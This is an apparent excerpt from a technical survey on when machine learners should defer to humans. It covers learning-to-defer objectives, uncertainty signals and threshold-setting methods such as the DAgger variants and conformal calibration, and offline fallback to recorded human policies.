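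On those conditions, clinicians working without AI failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. When the system deferred, they failed 42% of the time, about as often as when it showed them its wrong predictions. Needless treatment stayed at its original level, so deferring was still better than showing the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given too much weight to the conditions for which they saw a prediction. The Serengeti task had only one question per image, which makes either mistake less likely.

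A gate also changes the mix of cases a person sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of gate on chest X-rays in which one condition made up about 3% of the training examples. When the gates sent 10% of all cases to a human, they sent 38% to 48% of the cases with that condition. The researchers then had 226 people classify galaxies. Those who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a balanced set, apparently because they expected more variety and began to doubt correct answers. A person's error rate on an ordinary mix of cases may not hold for the mix a gate produces.

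### Learning to defer

The older way to build a gate, rejection learning, charges the machine a fixed penalty each time it passes on a case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the penalty with the human's actual loss and called the result learning to defer. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \big[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,\hat y_{L,i})+s_i\,\ell(y_i,\hat y_{H,i})\big],$$

where s_i is 1 if the machine passes on case i, y_i is the correct answer, ŷ_L and ŷ_H are the learner's and the human's answers, and ℓ measures how bad an answer is. They proved that the older method is equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise it can send cases to the wrong place. Their example is a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

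Madras and colleagues tested deferral to a human on records of criminal defendants, using a model that predicted who would reoffend. A program with information the model lacked stood in for the human, but the researchers reversed 30% of its answers about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best learning-to-defer systems still outperformed both the model and the program by deferring more often on older defendants. A threshold on the model's own score could not have adapted this way, because it was the same for every defendant.

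Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every error costs the same. The system should defer when

$$P(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{y}P(Y=y\mid x),$$

where Y is the correct answer and M the human's. The left side is the human's chance of being right in situation x. The right side is the chance that the best available guess from x is right. The human can have the higher chance because they may know things that x leaves out.

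To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag gave a classifier one extra answer, "defer". Let p_y be the probability it gives the correct answer and p_⊥ the probability it gives to deferring. On each example, training minimises

$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[M=Y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The second term counts only when the human was right, so the classifier learns to raise p_⊥ in situations where people do well. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output for each answer converges to that answer's true probability divided by 1 + P(M = Y | x), and the output for deferring converges to P(M = Y | x) divided by the same number. If the best guess has a 70% chance of being right and the human has an 80% chance, the outputs are 0.39 and 0.44, so the system defers.

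Training both parts together also lets a limited model focus on the cases the human handles badly. In 200 simulated problems where the model was restricted to a linear boundary between answers, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the model alone and comparing confidence scores afterwards.

### When a threshold on uncertainty is enough

Simple threshold gates do not estimate the human's error. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows when they can still perform as well as the best possible gate. The paper studies small models that pass cases to larger ones, but the same mathematics applies if a person takes the larger model's place. If each question to the human carries a penalty of c, the best gate defers when the human's chance of being right exceeds the learner's by more than c. A confidence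 threshold does equally well if ranking cases by the learner's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the human.

The original worked example meets this condition because the learner is less reliable on unfamiliar cases, and the human is more reliable than the learner on those cases. The condition always holds if the human is equally reliable on all cases.

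Handing a decision to the human may not reduce error when the learner and the human share a weakness. For example, a robot might sort parts while a remote operator watches through its camera. If 50 of 100 unfamiliar cases involve a new kind of part and the other 50 involve glare, handing over the glare cases may not help, because glare affects the operator too.

| Cases | Learner's errors | Operator's errors |
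|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar | 18 | 36 |
| 50 with a new part | 12 | 2 |
| 50 with glare | 20 | 25 |

Suppose the learner is always more uncertain about the cases it is more likely to get wrong. As the designer lowers the uncertainty threshold, the gate first sends the human the glare cases, for a total of 55 errors, and then the new parts as well, for a total of 45. Sending everything gives 63. A gate that compares the learner's error rate with the human's sends only the new parts, which gives 40 errors. No uncertainty threshold can match this, because any threshold low enough to send the new parts also sends the glare cases.

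Jitkrittum and colleagues also identify random outcomes as a problem. If nobody can predict the answer, the learner's confidence is rightly low, but asking a human doesn't help. A shift between training and use can also make the confidence scores unreliable, even when the second decision-maker is an expert.

### Decisions that change later situations

Counting errors case by case works for sorting photographs, but errors in reinforcement learning can compound, so a gate that delays handing a decision to the human may do so too late.

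Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with waiting one more step. Let V_L(s) be the expected total reward from situation s if the learner acts now, and V_H(s) the expected total if the human acts now. Both assume that the gate will share out the later decisions. With a cost c for each question, the gate opens when

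$$P\big(V_L(s)<V_H(s)-c\big)>\tau.$$

The probability reflects uncertainty about how the world responds to each action. The method uses past records to draw many plausible models of the patient, works backwards from the last step in each, and calculates the share of models in which deferring now is better. The threshold τ sets how large that share must be before the method defers.

One test used an artificial task in which the learner made its bad choices in situations that still gave high rewards, and the penalty came later. Other tests used a diabetes simulator and HIV treatment records. In the table, higher values are better, and the percentages are the share of decisions handed to the human policy.

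| Who decides | Artificial task | Diabetes simulator | HIV records, first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner alone | −1.8 | 13.2 | 5.8 |
| Human policy alone | 5.5 | 34.2 | 14.1 |
| Gate judging immediate reward | 5.6 (100%) | 36.8 (41%) | 9.7 (53%) |
| Gate judging long-term value | 8.0 (51%) | 36.9 (40%) | 14.8 (34%) |

In the artificial task, the gate based only on immediate reward did best when it deferred every time. The gate based on long-term reward did better than either policy alone, with half as many deferrals. In the diabetes task, considering long-term reward made almost no difference because the effects of treatment appeared quickly. In the HIV task, the long-term gate roughly matched the human policy while using it for only a third of decisions. No clinician took part in real time. The diabetes clinician was a policy the researchers had trained, and the alternative HIV treatment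 followed medical guidelines. The results show the benefit of considering long-term reward when the human's behaviour is known, but they don't measure how well real doctors would do after a handover.

A system can also learn when to switch between machine and human control while it operates. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, 2020) keeps a range of plausible estimates for how each party acts and how the environment responds, and narrows these ranges with experience. It uses a machine that has already learned to act alone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (2021) instead trains the machine for shared control, so that it can improve at the decisions it will have to make.

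### Estimating when the adviser is right

A gate that compares error rates needs an estimate of the human's reliability in each situation. The direct method is to collect cases with both the human's answer and the correct one, then train a model to predict where the human errs. Mozannar and Sontag did this with pictures of animals and vehicles. A typical annotator was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. They used human answers for 5,000 images to predict the human's errors on 50,000 more, then trained a gate on the result. The combined system was right on 96.3% of test images and sent about half of them to the human. Comparing separately trained confidence scores gave 95.1%, no better than the human alone, though it sent only about a fifth of the images to the human.

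A robot in training usually has no answer key, but it does have rewards. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate trust score for each situation and piece of advice. Part of the score looks back at what happened when the robot followed the advice:

$$o(s,a)=\frac{R_{\max}(s,a)-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}.$$

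Here R_max(s, a) is the highest total reward from any attempt that included advice a in situation s, and R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest of these values across all advice. If R_low is −10 and R_high is 90, advice whose best attempt earned 40 scores 0.5. The method also scores how consistent the advice is and how hesitant the person seems, and the lowest of the three scores limits how much the advice is trusted.

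In a simulated grid with one situation where the advice was wrong, the method worked well if the wrong advice varied. If the wrong advice was always the same, the method without the hesitation score learned more slowly than a robot with no adviser. Adding simulated signs of hesitation fixed this, but only when wrong advice usually came with hesitation.

Real people do not always hesitate when they are wrong. Scherf and colleagues had 28 people advise a robot that sorted objects by weight, which only the robot could feel. Coloured objects and matching labels on the boxes suggested sorting by colour instead. The participants gave good advice about reaching and grasping but often chose the wrong box. Without feedback on the results, they took a median of 1.60 seconds over the sorting decisions and 1.81 seconds over the others. Treating faster answers as more reliable would therefore have favoured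 the advice that was most often wrong. Response time was more useful when people knew that weight mattered and had to judge unfamiliar objects, because they took 2.56 seconds over these and 1.17 seconds over familiar ones.

Another approach is to estimate what the adviser can know. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, treat advice as less certain the farther the adviser is from the place it concerns. Designers can also ask people how sure they are, but people may misjudge their own certainty, as the University of Cambridge warns in *How sure is sure?*, a report on experiments with uncertain labels.

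A human's reliability also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's gate tracks the human's recent results and defers less when accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it did better than gates that assumed constant reliability. But in use it observes the human's accuracy only on the cases it sends, so if it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence when the radiologist recovers.

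All these methods are hard to apply in practice because designers seldom know the human's error rate on rare cases. Suppose a person gets 2 out of 20 unfamiliar cases wrong. The observed rate is 10%, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 32%, which includes the learner's error rate in the worked example. If such cases come up once in 1,000 decisions, collecting 20 of them takes about 20,000 decisions, and someone must also establish the right answers. A model that predicts the human's errors from more ordinary cases has to extrapolate, as the learner does. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its theory does not cover missing human answers or changes in human behaviour.

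Designers don't need a precise estimate of the human's error rate to justify a gate. The realistic gate in the worked example reduces total error as long as the human errs on fewer than 30.5% of the unfamiliar cases the gate catches. Evidence that the rate is comfortably below that level is enough, even if nobody knows whether it is 5% or 15%. One way to get this evidence is to have the learner and the human both answer a random sample of cases, including some that the gate would have left to the learner. The sample also shows whether the human's reliability is changing, but it will contain few of the rare cases unless designers deliberately seek them out.

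## Measuring the learner's uncertainty and setting the threshold

A gate also needs an estimate of how likely the learner is to be wrong. A working robot has no correct answers to compare its actions with, so designers use a number that the robot can compute at every step and that should be high when it is about to make a mistake. They then choose the threshold at which the gate opens and the robot asks the operator for help. If the number stays low during the mistakes that matter, adjusting the threshold won't fix the problem. Even when the number is a good indicator, a badly chosen threshold can make the robot ask far too often or never.

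### Signals from a single policy or critic

The cheapest signal is the spread of the policy's action probabilities. Designers usually measure it by entropy,

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s),$$

which is 0 when the policy puts all its probability on one action and 0.69 when it splits it equally between two. The policy has already computed the probabilities, so entropy costs almost nothing. But it mixes randomness with ignorance. A policy that has perfectly learned an even split between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right still has an entropy of 0.69 and will keep asking for help. Entropy also misses confident mistakes.

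A learner that estimates action values can measure its uncertainty by the gap between the highest estimates, as Clouse's did in 1996. This also requires nothing extra. A small gap may mean that the learner doesn't yet know which action is better, but it may also mean that the actions are equally good, in which case asking wastes the operator's time. If the estimate for a bad action is wrongly far above the rest, the gap is large and the learner does not ask. Rigter and colleagues describe a later variant that measures uncertainty by the value network's training loss, and they point out that it needs a hand-tuned threshold, as Clouse's rule did.

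### Disagreement among several estimators

Designers cannot tell from a single critic whether its estimate is based on data or guesswork, so they train several critics separately, from different random starting weights and often on different samples of the data. The critics' estimates converge where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce.

Suppose five critics estimate the value of the robot's next move as 0.62, 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59, with a standard deviation of about 0.016. In another situation their estimates are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. A threshold of 0.1 opens the gate only in the second situation. The average estimates are 0.60 and 0.56, so a gate based only on the average would hardly distinguish the two situations.

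An ensemble can also consist of policies. Disagreement then means that their predictions of the demonstrator's action vary, whereas in an ensemble of critics it means that the estimates of an action's return vary. Both kinds of disagreement mainly reflect epistemic uncertainty, and neither reveals an error that all the members share. For example, five policies trained on demonstrations with the same habitual gripper tilt would all reproduce the tilt and hardly disagree.

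The computation an ensemble needs grows in proportion to its number of members. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) instead gets a spread of actions from one network by using dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass. This takes less memory and training than an ensemble, but the robot still has to run the network several times to compare the actions.

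Another economy is to share most of one network and give it several outputs, or heads, each with its own value estimates. Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, in *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, used ten heads and wanted a measure that would ignore unimportant disagreements. Suppose two heads value a pair of actions at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and in another situation at (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). The heads prefer different actions both times, but only in the first situation does much depend on the choice. Chen and colleagues convert each head's values into action probabilities π_k and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

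$$U=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_k \pi_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_k H(\pi_k),$$

which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. It comes to about 0.11 in the first situation and 0.001 in the second. If every head rates two actions as equal, U is zero, so this measure avoids the needless questions that plain entropy produces. It does depend on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten turns the first pair of estimates into (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the divergence falls to 0.001.

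### Counts and distance from the training data

The simplest sign that a learner is uncertain about a situation is that it has rarely encountered it. After n attempts at an action, the standard error of its observed success rate is at most 0.5/√n, which is 0.25 after four attempts and 0.05 after a hundred. A table of counts is easy to keep when there are only a few thousand possible situations, and some methods that learn from recordings use a count as their threshold. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a robot that counted them would treat nearly every image as new.

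Rigter and colleagues dealt with this by letting nearby experience count in part. An attempt that passed through situation s′ adds

$$K(s,s')=e^{-\lVert s-s'\rVert^2/l}$$

to the count for s, where l sets how far experience carries. An attempt at exactly the same place counts as 1, and one at a distance of √l counts as 0.37. They keep separate totals for successes and failures, which give both an estimated chance of success and a standard deviation for it. A count of visits alone would miss the difference between a robot that has succeeded a thousand times at some spot and one that has failed there a thousand times.

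Distance from the training data works similarly. Chernova and Veloso's learner measured the distance to its nearest known example, which requires storing and searching the examples or some summary of them. With images, raw distance is a poor guide to danger. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels but may not affect the right action, while a plug that is two millimetres out of line changes very few. Recent methods therefore measure distance in a network's internal features, where irrelevant differences should be smaller. These methods still measure unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to difficulty.

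### Variance of returns

A learner can know a situation well and still be unable to predict how things will turn out. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, based a gate called HULA on this. Besides Q, the average return, their learner estimates M, the average of the squared return. The variance of the return is then M − Q². After each step with reward r, the learner moves M towards

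$$r^2+2\gamma\,r\,Q'+\gamma^2M',$$

where Q′ and M′ are its estimates for the next situation. This is the square of r + γR′, multiplied out and averaged, with R′ as the return from the next situation onwards. (The formula printed in the paper omits the r in the middle term.) The extra cost is one more estimator. The learner trains without any human help, and asks for it only in use, whenever the variance reaches the threshold.

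If a move leads to a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, Q and M are both 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A move that is certain to succeed or certain to fail has a variance of 0. HULA therefore never asks for help when the robot is sure to fail, which may be when help would do the most good. Singi and colleagues argue that a predictable outcome leaves less for an expert to improve, but this holds only if that outcome is good.

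HULA was tested in grid worlds with a program as the expert. In one, the robot had to get past traps on slippery ground, where its moves went in the chosen direction 45% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The expert's moves never slipped. HULA was compared with learners that could call the expert during training and were penalized for each call. Each of these learners made about 70,000 calls during training, while HULA made none. After training, HULA earned about as much reward as they did for the same number of calls.

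HULA did worse on a map with a shortcut between the traps. The learners that trained with the expert walked to the shortcut and called for help there, while HULA, which trained alone, had learned to avoid the dangerous area. On another map, where the robot could see only the 25 squares around it and often could not tell where it was, HULA did better than the alternative when it could make three to eight calls.

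The slippery map suits this signal unusually well because calling the expert removed the randomness, whereas a person advising a real robot usually faces the same slippery floor. Asking about an unpredictable outcome is more useful when the person can see something the robot cannot, as the expert could on the third map.

### Thresholds set by hand

The simplest way to set a threshold is to try several values and keep the best. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) did this twice over, because its gate has two conditions. It is one of several methods descended from DAgger. At each step, an ensemble of policies proposes an average action ā, and the expert supplies a_exp. The system carries out the learner's action only if

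$$\lVert \bar a-a_{\text{exp}}\rVert^2\le\tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\le\chi,$$

where σ² is the variance of the ensemble's proposals. Otherwise it carries out the expert's.

In experiments on a simulated running robot, the disagreement rule alone trained a better learner than the deviation rule alone for the same loss of performance while learner and expert shared control. Tests on a simulated pendulum suggested that this was because the disagreement rule kept the learner near situations it had seen, whereas the deviation rule also let it act in unfamiliar and dangerous situations where its action happened to match the expert's. Using both rules together was always more cautious than using either alone, and in one setting it also trained a slightly better learner.

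The approach assumes that experts keep well away from danger, so an unfamiliar situation is probably a risky one. This assumption fails for tasks like pushing a plug into a socket, where every good demonstration comes close to failure. The gate makes training safer but doesn't save the expert any work, because the expert still has to supply an action at every step, as the successor paper *CubeDAgger* (2025) makes explicit. The paper leaves the choice of τ and χ to the user.

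### Thresholds learned from takeovers

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) based the threshold on a person's behaviour. A driver watched a car weave between stationary vehicles, took over when the situation seemed unsafe, and handed control back once it was safe. At each takeover, the system logged how much its ensemble of policies disagreed. After training, Kelly and colleagues set the threshold at the average of the last quarter of the log, since earlier entries came from policies that had learned much less.

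In simulation, the trained car started from situations on either side of the uncertainty threshold. When it started below the threshold, it had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre. When it started above, it had 7.5 collisions and 12.1 road departures per kilometre. Tripling the threshold caused dangerous parts of the road to be labelled safe, and cutting it to a third caused safe parts to be labelled dangerous.

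This threshold served as a warning for the finished policy, and using it as a gate would raise two problems. First, because the threshold is an average, the gate would probably have stayed closed at many of the moments when the driver stepped in, and at about half of them if the logged values were roughly symmetrical. Second, the threshold depends on the driver's timing. A driver who tends to take over late, after the car is well off course and the policies disagree strongly, will produce a threshold that is too high. This error could be substantial, since Zhang and colleagues found that the same operator's timing could vary by more than three seconds on the same video.

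### Why requests end at a different level

A gate with one threshold can switch on and off repeatedly when uncertainty stays near that threshold. Suppose the uncertainty over eight steps is 0.08, 0.11, 0.09, 0.12, 0.07, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.1 produces three requests, each lasting one step. If a request starts above 0.1 but ends only below 0.05, there is one request, which lasts until the final step. Engineers call this use of two thresholds hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds.

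Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, calculate how fewer, longer takeovers save the operator time. If each change of control takes L units of time and each action takes one, ten takeovers of two actions take 20L + 20 units, because each takeover involves two changes of control. Two takeovers of ten actions take 4L + 20. With L = 5, the same 20 human actions take 120 units in the first case and 40 in the second.

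LazyDAgger improves on SafeDAgger, which trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. With this prediction, the supervisor does not have to act at every step, but SafeDAgger also uses it to decide when to end a takeover, and often returns control to the robot too soon. The supervisor's actions are available during a takeover, so LazyDAgger compares them directly with the robot's proposed actions and returns control only when the difference falls below a stricter limit.

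LazyDAgger switched control between the robot and the supervisor 60% less often than SafeDAgger, on average, in three simulated tasks where the supervisor was a trained program. It did the same on a real fabric-handling task and succeeded more often. LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so the robot sees a wider range of situations, which may account for some of the improvement in its policy.

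### Budgets and percentiles

An operator may find it easier to decide how often a robot may interrupt than to choose a level of ensemble variance. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the operator set the share α of steps at which the robot may request help. The robot scores all the situations it has visited and places the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of those scores. With α = 0.01, the gate would have opened for the highest-scoring 1% of those situations.

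ThriftyDAgger has the robot request human help when either of two scores exceeds its threshold. The first is novelty, the variance in an ensemble of policies. The second is risk, defined as one minus an estimate of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. Risk identifies bottlenecks that novelty misses, such as when a ring touches the cylinder it has to slide over. The robot has seen this situation many times but still gets the ring stuck. A request ends only when the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below its median for past situations.

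The main test was the ring task in simulation. The table shows averages per successful training attempt and how often each robot then succeeded alone.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (human decides) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49% |
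| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

The two scores evidently detect different problems, since performance fell by 24 percentage points when either was removed. But ThriftyDAgger's takeovers were long, and the human supplied about twice as many actions per attempt as under HG-DAgger, so part of its lead may come from having more human data. It also requested help on nearly twice the 1% of steps that the operator had allowed, because each score has its own allowance. Novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

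In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the person found 33 pairs. The figures were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with LazyDAgger, and 3.0 tasks and 18 pairs with SafeDAgger. When people had to watch the robots constantly and decide themselves when to step in, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and the people had no time for the game.

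Setting the threshold at a percentile of the uncertainty scores determines how often the robot asks for help under familiar conditions, but not how often it makes mistakes. Early in training, most mistakes may fall outside the top 1% of scores, so the robot doesn't ask for help with them. Later, the top 1% may contain no mistakes, but the robot still asks.

In reinforcement learning, the uncertainty scores also shift as the learner improves, so a threshold set at a percentile of the first hour's scores soon goes out of date. Chen and colleagues' Active DQN compares the current uncertainty only with that of recent steps. When it ranks high enough among them, the learner requests help and the expert supplies five actions in a row. The learner trains on rewards as usual, with an extra penalty whenever the value of the expert's action does not exceed every other action's value by a fixed margin.

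The table gives the median number of training steps needed to solve three standard simulated tasks: swinging up a two-part pendulum, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and landing a spacecraft. The learner used ten heads. On each task, every method except the first received the same number of demonstrated actions. Full training on the spacecraft task was 500,000 steps.

| When demonstrations came | Pendulum | Car | Spacecraft |
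|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 57,000 | 210,000 | 260,000 |
| All before training | 38,000 | 140,000 | 500,000 |
| At every step until the budget ran out | 45,000 | 170,000 | 310,000 |
| At random moments | 31,000 | 100,000 | 217,500 |
| When the learner was uncertain | 25,000 | 85,000 | 205,000 |

The learner was fastest every time when it asked for demonstrations while uncertain, but asking at random times saved most of the same steps: 26,000 of 32,000 on the pendulum and 110,000 of 125,000 on the car. Much of the benefit therefore comes from spreading the demonstrations over training. Chen and colleagues also tried a second signal, the variance produced by adjustable noise in the network's weights. With this signal, the learner needed far fewer steps than with random timing on the spacecraft (47,500 against 160,000) but more on the car (230,000 against 170,000).

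The experts in these tests were programs that had not fully mastered the tasks, and the learners generally outperformed them. On the spacecraft task, a consistently mediocre expert did little harm to Active DQN's final score, while an otherwise perfect expert that acted at random 40% of the time slowed learning and lowered the final score. This seems to be the opposite of cloning, where random errors are easier to remove than consistent ones. A likely reason is that correcting a random error by majority vote takes many answers to the same question, and a learner that asks sparingly gets only one. Rewards can correct a consistent weakness because the learner can try a different action and find that it earns more.

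Rigter and colleagues replaced the budget with a price. Before each attempt, their system compares the cost of a human demonstration, c_d, with the cost of a failure, c_f, both in human time. The cost it assigns to letting the robot try is

$$(1-\hat p-\alpha\hat\sigma)\,c_f,$$

where p̂ is the robot's estimated chance of success, σ̂ the standard deviation of that estimate, and α sets how strongly the system favours options it knows little about. Suppose a demonstration takes one minute, a failure costs five, p̂ is 0.7 and α is 1. If σ̂ is 0.05, the robot's cost is 1.25 minutes and the human does the task. If σ̂ is 0.15, the cost is 0.75 minutes and the robot tries.

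More uncertainty therefore makes this system less likely to request human help, the reverse of the other gates described here. The rationale is that an attempt with an uncertain outcome gives more information about what the robot can do. That makes sense when a failure only means taking time to reset the robot, but much less when it could injure someone. The experiments also assumed that the human always succeeds.

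### Conformal calibration

A percentile of training scores can be misleading, because a policy is usually more certain about the situations it trained on than about new ones. Conformal calibration uses fresh attempts instead and comes with a guarantee. The designer runs the finished policy, keeps n successful attempts, and records the highest uncertainty score in each. The threshold τ is the k-th smallest of these scores, where

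$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

The guarantee is that the next successful attempt will open the gate with probability at most α:

$$P(u_{n+1}>\tau)\le\alpha .$$

The proof is a counting argument that assumes the new attempt is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any rank. With 99 calibration attempts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and the new score can exceed it only by ranking in the top 5 out of 100. With fewer than 19 calibration attempts, even the highest score is too low a threshold to guarantee that a new score exceeds it at most 5% of the time.

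Setting the threshold from the highest score in each attempt matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. If a threshold gives a false alarm on 1% of steps and the alarms are independent, an attempt of 200 steps has an 87% chance of at least one.

The guarantee covers needless requests, averaged over possible sets of calibration attempts, but not missed failures. A gate driven by random numbers would satisfy it while catching about 5% of failures. A designer could limit missed failures by calibrating on failed attempts, but would first have to let the robot fail enough times.

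Exchangeability also fails as soon as the policy changes. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) encountered this problem in *Reward-DAgger* when they compared methods for requesting help over several rounds of training. After every round, three of the methods needed 50 new attempts to recalibrate their thresholds, and two of those also required retraining the models that produced their scores. On real robots, where only 20 attempts were available per round, calibration was so unstable that Li and colleagues left all three out. Exchangeability can also fail when the policy stays the same, if the robot's surroundings change.

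### Newer robot policies

Many recent robots use diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a movement. These policies can represent a driver who sometimes goes left and sometimes right without averaging the two. Two samples from the same policy may therefore differ widely when nothing is wrong, so their spread is a poor measure of the learner's uncertainty. Ensembles also take a lot of compute when the networks are large.

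A diffusion policy is trained to remove noise from recorded actions. Diff-DAgger (2025) measures how badly the policy does this for the action it is about to take, and treats a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. To estimate uncertainty, UCF, from the same period, clusters the directions in which the policy would refine positions near the current one, then combines the difference between clusters with the spread inside each. VR-DAgger (2026) returns to dropout and applies it to a diffusion policy.

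Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, monitor the features that pass from the part of such a policy that interprets images and text to the part that produces movements. They find the main directions in which these features vary across demonstrations, and measure how much of the current feature vector z lies outside them:

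$$s=\lVert (I-P)(z-\mu)\rVert ,$$

where μ is the average feature vector and P projects onto the main directions. Their first threshold is a quantile of the highest scores in successful attempts, much as in conformal calibration but without the correction for sample size.

The gate then adjusts the threshold after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the gate lowers the threshold. If the expert does nearly what the robot would have done, the request probably came too early, so the gate raises it. This method depends on the expert being right. If the robot has copied a bad habit from the same expert, their actions will match whenever the habit appears, and the gate will raise the threshold, making requests less frequent.

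*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, treats the timing of requests as a separate design choice from who makes them, and TimelyDAgger's experiments show that timing matters a lot. On a simulated drawer task, the researchers set when the expert took over and kept the number of expert actions used for training the same. The retrained robot succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% of the time when the expert waited until step 80, just before the difficult part. Early takeovers had used the expert's effort on movements the robot could already do.

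TimelyDAgger produced the best retrained policy in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. In all 15, a program acted as the expert and a fixed rule imitated a human's decision to step in. The method also did best on a real cable-insertion task, but this evidence is weaker because the paper reports selected runs of 30 trials.

Li and colleagues' gate, Reward-DAgger, replaces the policy's uncertainty with a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. The gate opens if progress falls steadily by at least 0.05 over the last 75 steps, or shows no upward trend over the last 225. Because the signal comes from outside the policy, it can catch a confident mistake, and the threshold remains valid when the policy is retrained. Settings tuned on a single simulated task did not transfer reliably to other tasks, but those tuned jointly on several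 tasks transferred much better. Li and colleagues used one of the jointly tuned sets on real robots without changing it.

On four real tasks, robots that began with 39 successes in 80 trials reached 51 after two rounds of human corrections with Reward-DAgger. They reached 44 with Diff-DAgger and 42 with ThriftyDAgger, both of which often interrupted attempts that were going well. With so few trials, the differences between methods could be partly luck. Reward-DAgger also responds late, so a robot may fumble a grasp for several seconds or drop a glass before the gate opens. Ensemble disagreement can give an earlier warning, but only if the policies choose different actions in unfamiliar situations.

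*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal in reinforcement learning. Its gate adds up how far recent gains in the value estimate fall short of an expected rate, so a brief dip while the robot regrips an object should not trigger it. When the gate opens, a second policy takes control and steers the robot towards a good situation that it reached after a similar problem in the past. A person steps in only if that fails. On five real tasks, adding UniIntervene to Luo and colleagues' method cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, and final success was 88%, compared with 81% without it.

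The second policy learned by imitating past recoveries, including some by human operators, so it could repeat the operators' errors even when no one was at the controls. Deng and colleagues limit this by keeping only recoveries that led to a situation with a high estimated value. This removes failed recoveries if the value estimates are right, but it keeps clumsy ones that eventually worked.

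## Falling back on recorded human behaviour where data are thin

Most of the gates described so far hand control to a person who is available to respond, but often there is only a record of what people did. A hospital has years of treatment charts, or a power company has logs of how its operators ran a gas turbine, but neither will let a learner experiment on patients or turbines. The learner has to produce a finished policy from the record alone, which researchers call offline or batch reinforcement learning.

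A gate can make the learner copy the *baseline policy*, the human policy that produced the record, wherever the record has too few examples to justify a change. The goal is to do at least as well as the baseline with high probability. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) explain in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that this matters because the results of a medical treatment or a change in crop management may take years to appear, so a bad policy could stay in use for a long time.

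### Why rarely tried actions look good

Suppose ten unusual treatments each work 30% of the time, and doctors have tried each once. The chance that at least one worked is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If one did, the learner estimates its success rate at 100% and ranks it above a standard treatment that worked in 120 of 200 cases. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high, and estimates are noisiest for actions people rarely tried.

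A learner that could experiment would try the treatment, see it fail and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't make that correction. The overestimate also spreads to earlier situations, so one lucky outcome raises the estimated value of every path towards it.

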